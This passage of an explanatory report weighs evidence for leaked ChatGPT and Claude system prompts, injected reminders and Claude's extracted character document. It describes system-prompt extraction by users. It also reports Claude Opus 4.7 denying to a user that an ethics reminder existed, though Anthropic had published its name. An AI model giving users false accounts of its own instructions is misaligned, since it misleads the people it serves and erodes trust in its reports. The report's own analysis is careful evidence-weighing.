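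The June copy has faults too. It introduces a citation marker that "looks like this" but shows none, so the marker evidently disappeared between the model and the web page. It also describes two tools missing from Rehberger's overview, one for editing documents beside the chat and one for searching uploaded files. OpenAI may have added them in the intervening five weeks, or the two accounts may have had different features. These copies make it very likely that Walls was extracting a real prompt, but they don't prove that every word of Walls's version is accurate, since OpenAI may have edited the prompt between May and June.

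### Two leaks from GPT-5

The o3 prompt also supports the text that Tommy Hughes extracted from GPT-5 through the API, because both contain the odd word "oververbosity". The June copy of o3's prompt sets a "Penalty for oververbosity" of 3.0. In Hughes's text, the line has become "Desired oververbosity", with a value of 3 and an explanation of the scale. Hughes's text also lists three "channels" for the model's output (analysis, commentary and final), and all three appear in Rehberger's overview of o3.

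This looks like OpenAI reusing its own template. If GPT-5 had been reciting o3's prompt, the line would more likely have kept its old wording. Still, Willison was right to say only "I suspect", because he had no second extraction of the full text from GPT-5. He asked OpenAI to document what it adds.

A much longer text, supposedly GPT-5's system prompt in ChatGPT, had appeared on GitHub and Reddit that month. TechBriefly considered its authenticity unproven. It reported that users of Hacker News, a technology forum, doubted that others could reproduce the text and suggested it might be a decoy or a "canary", a text planted so that its owner can detect or trace a leak. OpenAI had not confirmed the prompt.

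TechBriefly also pointed out that OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system that routes requests between models, which seemed to contradict the idea of a single fixed prompt. This is a good reason to doubt that the leak was GPT-5's only prompt, but a routed system can use several, and the leak could have been one of them.

Some of the forum's suspicion was about style. One user thought that two lines near the top, "Image input capabilities: Enabled" and "Personality: v2", sounded like a computer in a science-fiction film. Both lines are also in *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, which reproduces a prompt from October 2024, ten months before the disputed leak. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) reproduces a GPT-4o prompt dated September 2025 that contains both lines and the same ban on reproducing song lyrics "or any other copyrighted material" as the disputed text.

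So the lines that seemed fake were probably standard OpenAI wording. That removes one objection, but these lines lend little support to the new parts of the leak, because a forger could have copied them from an older leak and a model could have repeated them from training. The most striking new part was an instruction not to end answers with offers such as "would you like me to". Forum users objected that ChatGPT still made such offers all the time. This is weak evidence against the leak, because Grok had also broken an instruction that xAI later confirmed, and a company has most reason to forbid a habit that its model already has.

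Neither TechBriefly nor the forum users it cited offered direct evidence of a decoy. Independent extractions of the new instructions would have made the leak much more credible.

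## Claude: injected reminders, unpublished sections and the character document

The copyright instruction that Walls extracted from Claude Opus 4 on 23 May 2025 was an injected reminder, not part of the system prompt. Injected reminders are short instructions that Anthropic's software adds during a conversation, in this case inside the user's message. Claude attributed the text to Walls, so the claim about who wrote it is the hardest of the leak's four claims to settle here.

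A system prompt's position helps a model tell who wrote it, but an injected reminder appears in the same message as the user's words, so it was natural for Claude to attribute it to the user. The mistake is mild evidence that the text was real, because a model inventing an instruction from Anthropic would more likely have attributed it to Anthropic. But outside the company, only Walls could know that Walls had not typed it.

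### The reminders that Anthropic names

Anthropic later confirmed that such reminders exist. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish page that gives the prompts in English, contains versions from November 2025 and January 2026 and marks the changes between them. The January version lists six reminders that Anthropic may send, either because the user's message triggered a classifier (a program that flags certain messages) or for some other reason. Their names are ethics_reminder, ip_reminder, long_conversation_reminder, image_reminder, system_warning and cyber_warning. The page marks only long_conversation_reminder as new, so ip_reminder was on the list by 24 November 2025, six months after Walls's post. "IP" presumably stands for intellectual property, which would make ip_reminder the reminder Walls extracted, or a later version of it.

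This confirms that the reminders exist but not their wording. Anthropic explains the purpose of only one, long_conversation_reminder, which it adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in a long chat. Anthropic also warns Claude in the prompt that users can add text in the same place, inside tags presented as Anthropic's. So Anthropic recognised that Claude could mistake a user's text for Anthropic's, the opposite of the mistake Claude made with Walls.

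*Injection Attempts*, a page on a documentation site, gives leaked wording for five of the six reminders. The entry for the copyright reminder is empty, so Walls's text can't be checked against it. The page's long_conversation_reminder tells Claude not to begin by calling a question "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent". This closely resembles a sentence in the Claude 4 system prompt, which Anthropic published. A reminder meant to repeat Claude's instructions should contain such sentences, but a model inventing a reminder could also have copied them from the system prompt.

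The cyber_warning mentions a particular type of malicious program, so it can't be a fixed text that accompanies every flagged message. Either Anthropic's software fills in the details, or Claude made up a warning to suit the conversation. Readers can check the page against the passage that Anthropic has published, and the copy isn't exact. It turns the list of reminders into bullet points and leaves out the explanation of long_conversation_reminder.

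### The reminder that Claude denied

Claude brought up one of these reminders unprompted in an exchange from May 2026. *The first rule of ethics reminders*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes how its author sent Claude Opus 4.7 the question "How are you?" written backwards. In its visible reasoning, Claude remarked that "the ethics reminder" seemed to have triggered automatically. When the author asked about the reminder, Claude denied that it existed, and the same happened in another session. After seeing a screenshot of its own reasoning, Claude talked about its system prompt but hinted that it had hallucinated the reminder. Its later reasoning mentioned an instruction in the reminder not to make users aware of it.

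The author had used only one account and could not rule out confabulation. They tried asking Claude about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist, to see whether it would claim to have one. This would have been a useful control, but by then any such request switched the chat to an older model. After the author let Claude read a draft of the post, Claude's reasoning again treated the original reminder as real, but this adds no evidence because Claude had just read about it.

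The post doesn't mention that Anthropic had already published the reminder's name, ethics_reminder, in the prompt for Opus 4.7 dated 16 April 2026. So Claude hadn't invented the reminder, and the flat denial was wrong. The author also argues that Claude mentioned the reminder before anyone asked about it. That is weaker evidence if the name was in Claude's context from the start, because Claude could have seen a strange message and guessed that a reminder had come with it. The reminder exists, but it's unclear whether Anthropic's software sent one in that chat.

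The denial has several possible explanations. The leaked ethics_reminder in *Injection Attempts* tells Claude not to mention it, which matches what the author saw in Claude's reasoning. The match is only modest support, since it is easy to guess that a hidden instruction would require secrecy. The author also suggested that the software might attach a reminder for only one turn, so it would be gone when Claude answered the next message.

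### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024. Willison (2024) recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first set covered three models, with prompts dated 12 July, and applied only to the chat products. By September 2026 each model had its own page with dated revisions. But Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic still did not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

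In late October 2026, Anthropic's index page did not indicate that the core prompt had other versions. By late November, Anthropic had added a note that it publishes only the version used for some chats without web search. A leak that differs from the published prompt may therefore be an accurate copy of another version.

*Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Kuberwastaken, 2026), a leak from June 2026, shows the kind of difference to expect between leaked and published prompts. In the leaked text, Claude is told to answer questions about Anthropic's API by searching the documentation, whereas in the published prompt it is told to point the user to the documentation site. The leaked version evidently comes from a chat with web search on, so this difference doesn't show that the leak is false. Two sentences about ending abusive conversations match the published prompt word for word, which supports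 the leak, though anyone could have copied them once Anthropic had published them.

### The annotated Claude 4 prompt

Two days after Walls posted the copyright reminder, Willison (2025) discussed both published and leaked text in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. He first went through the prompt Anthropic had released for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It lacked the tool descriptions, so he used a longer copy extracted by Pliny (@elder_plinius), whose copies of GPT-4o's prompt he had compared a month earlier.

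Pliny's copy begins with the material Anthropic published. This match makes the rest of the copy more likely to be accurate, but the unpublished part was long. The web search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens, and Willison had no official text to compare them with.

Willison did find a false statement in the leaked part. It lists the code libraries available in artifacts, the small apps that Claude can build inside a chat, and says that no others are installed, but he knew that Pyodide also worked. This is weak evidence against the leak, because real prompts can contain mistakes or simplifications. Even the published part gave Claude's reliable knowledge cutoff as January 2025, while Anthropic's table of models gave March as the cutoff for training data. Willison guessed that Anthropic chose the earlier date deliberately, to stop Claude from answering confidently about months it only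 partly knew.

One of the leaked lines is an instruction to Claude never to use "voice_note" blocks. The same sentence opens Kuberwastaken's leak, which came a year later from a different model, Fable 5. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same sentence independently, but Pliny's copy had been on GitHub that whole year, so Fable 5 could have learned the line in training.

The leaked search instructions also forbid Claude to quote song lyrics in any form. In September 2026 Willison found a long new section about lyrics in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. He doubted it was a coincidence that the section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He may be right about the timing, but if Pliny's copy is accurate, Anthropic was already giving Claude a similar rule 15 months earlier, in a part of the prompt it didn't publish. A rule may therefore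 appear in the published prompts long after Claude first received it.

### The rules for ending a conversation

The same revision removed a passage in Fable 5's published prompt that allowed Claude to use a tool called end_conversation when a user was abusive, after a single warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked about it, Claude said it could end a chat at the user's request, after checking that they understood this was permanent. Claude said it could also end a chat with an abusive user as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. It said that these rules came from "a different layer", one of several blocks that follow the core prompt. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the system prompt remained unpublished.

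Anthropic's index page later confirmed his conclusion, but Claude's answer was not strong evidence for it. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement had described both uses, including the attempts at redirection and the request for confirmation. Fable 5.1's training data ran to June 2026, so Claude could have learned all of this in training. The announcement doesn't mention a warning, but the published Fable 5 prompt does.

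Claude's explanation about layers could also have been a plausible guess. Claude told Willison why he couldn't find the rules on Anthropic's page, which suggests he had already said they were missing. A model can report what is in its context, but it can also make up a reason for a discrepancy that the user points out.

Asking Claude to end the chat would have been a better test. A model normally needs a description of a tool in its context to call it. If Claude had closed the chat, so that Willison could send no more messages, he would have known that the tool was available and that the published prompt was incomplete. Anthropic's announcement of the feature includes a demonstration of Claude ending a chat when asked. The test would not have confirmed the wording of the rules, which Willison had only in Claude's summary.

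Asking Claude for the exact wording may still produce an incomplete list of its tools. In April 2026 Willison, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude for exact copies of all its tool descriptions and listed the 23 tools it named. The list doesn't include end_conversation, which Anthropic had given to Opus 4 and 4.1 the year before. The tool may not have been available in that chat, or Claude may have left it out. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 also refers to "deferred" tools, which Claude has to search for before it can use them, so a list of the tools in the context may not include every tool Claude has.

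### The document on Claude's character

In November 2025, Richard Weiss extracted a document that was apparently not in Claude's context. He was extracting the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release when some of the outputs included a section called "soul_overview". He had good reason to suspect a hallucination, because in his experience Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to hallucinate sections at the start of their system prompts. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). The full document was 14,000 tokens long, or roughly 11,000 words, and described the values and character that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

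Weiss came to think that Anthropic had used the document to train Claude. If so, extraction works differently, because the model has no copy in its context. Instead, training has adjusted its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each part of the text makes the next part likely. Models can usually reproduce a long passage this way only if they have seen it many times. Where the memory is weak, they fill in something that fits, which may read just as well as the original.

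Weiss's repeat check was therefore informative. Chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness, so small differences build up quickly in invented text. Suppose a new output had a 99% chance of matching the first at each token. A 1,000-token passage would then match completely only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). Near-perfect agreement across ten outputs means the model gave one choice a probability close to 1 at nearly every word, as it would when reproducing a memorised text.

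The check could not show who had written the text or whether Claude had memorised it correctly. Each regenerated response also started from the same conversation, so anything earlier in the chat that pushed Claude towards a particular wording would have affected all ten outputs.

Willison saw the document but chose not to write about it while it was unconfirmed. On 2 December Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the extracted text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document, including through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. She added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic's staff had called it the "soul doc", a name Askell said Claude had picked up on.

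Askell's statement establishes where the document came from, which the ten matching outputs could not do. But Askell was describing extractions in general and did not say which passages were wrong, so a reader can trust the main ideas of Weiss's copy but not every sentence. Even the title may not have been in the original, since Claude could have learned the nickname from other training material.

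Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, on 21 January 2026. Readers can't use it to check every part of Weiss's copy. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at more than 35,000 tokens, two and a half times that of the text Weiss recovered, and Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising it. A passage that appears in both is almost certainly genuine. If a sentence is only in Weiss's copy, Claude may have recalled it wrongly, or Anthropic may have cut it before publication. Readers would need the version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5 to tell which.
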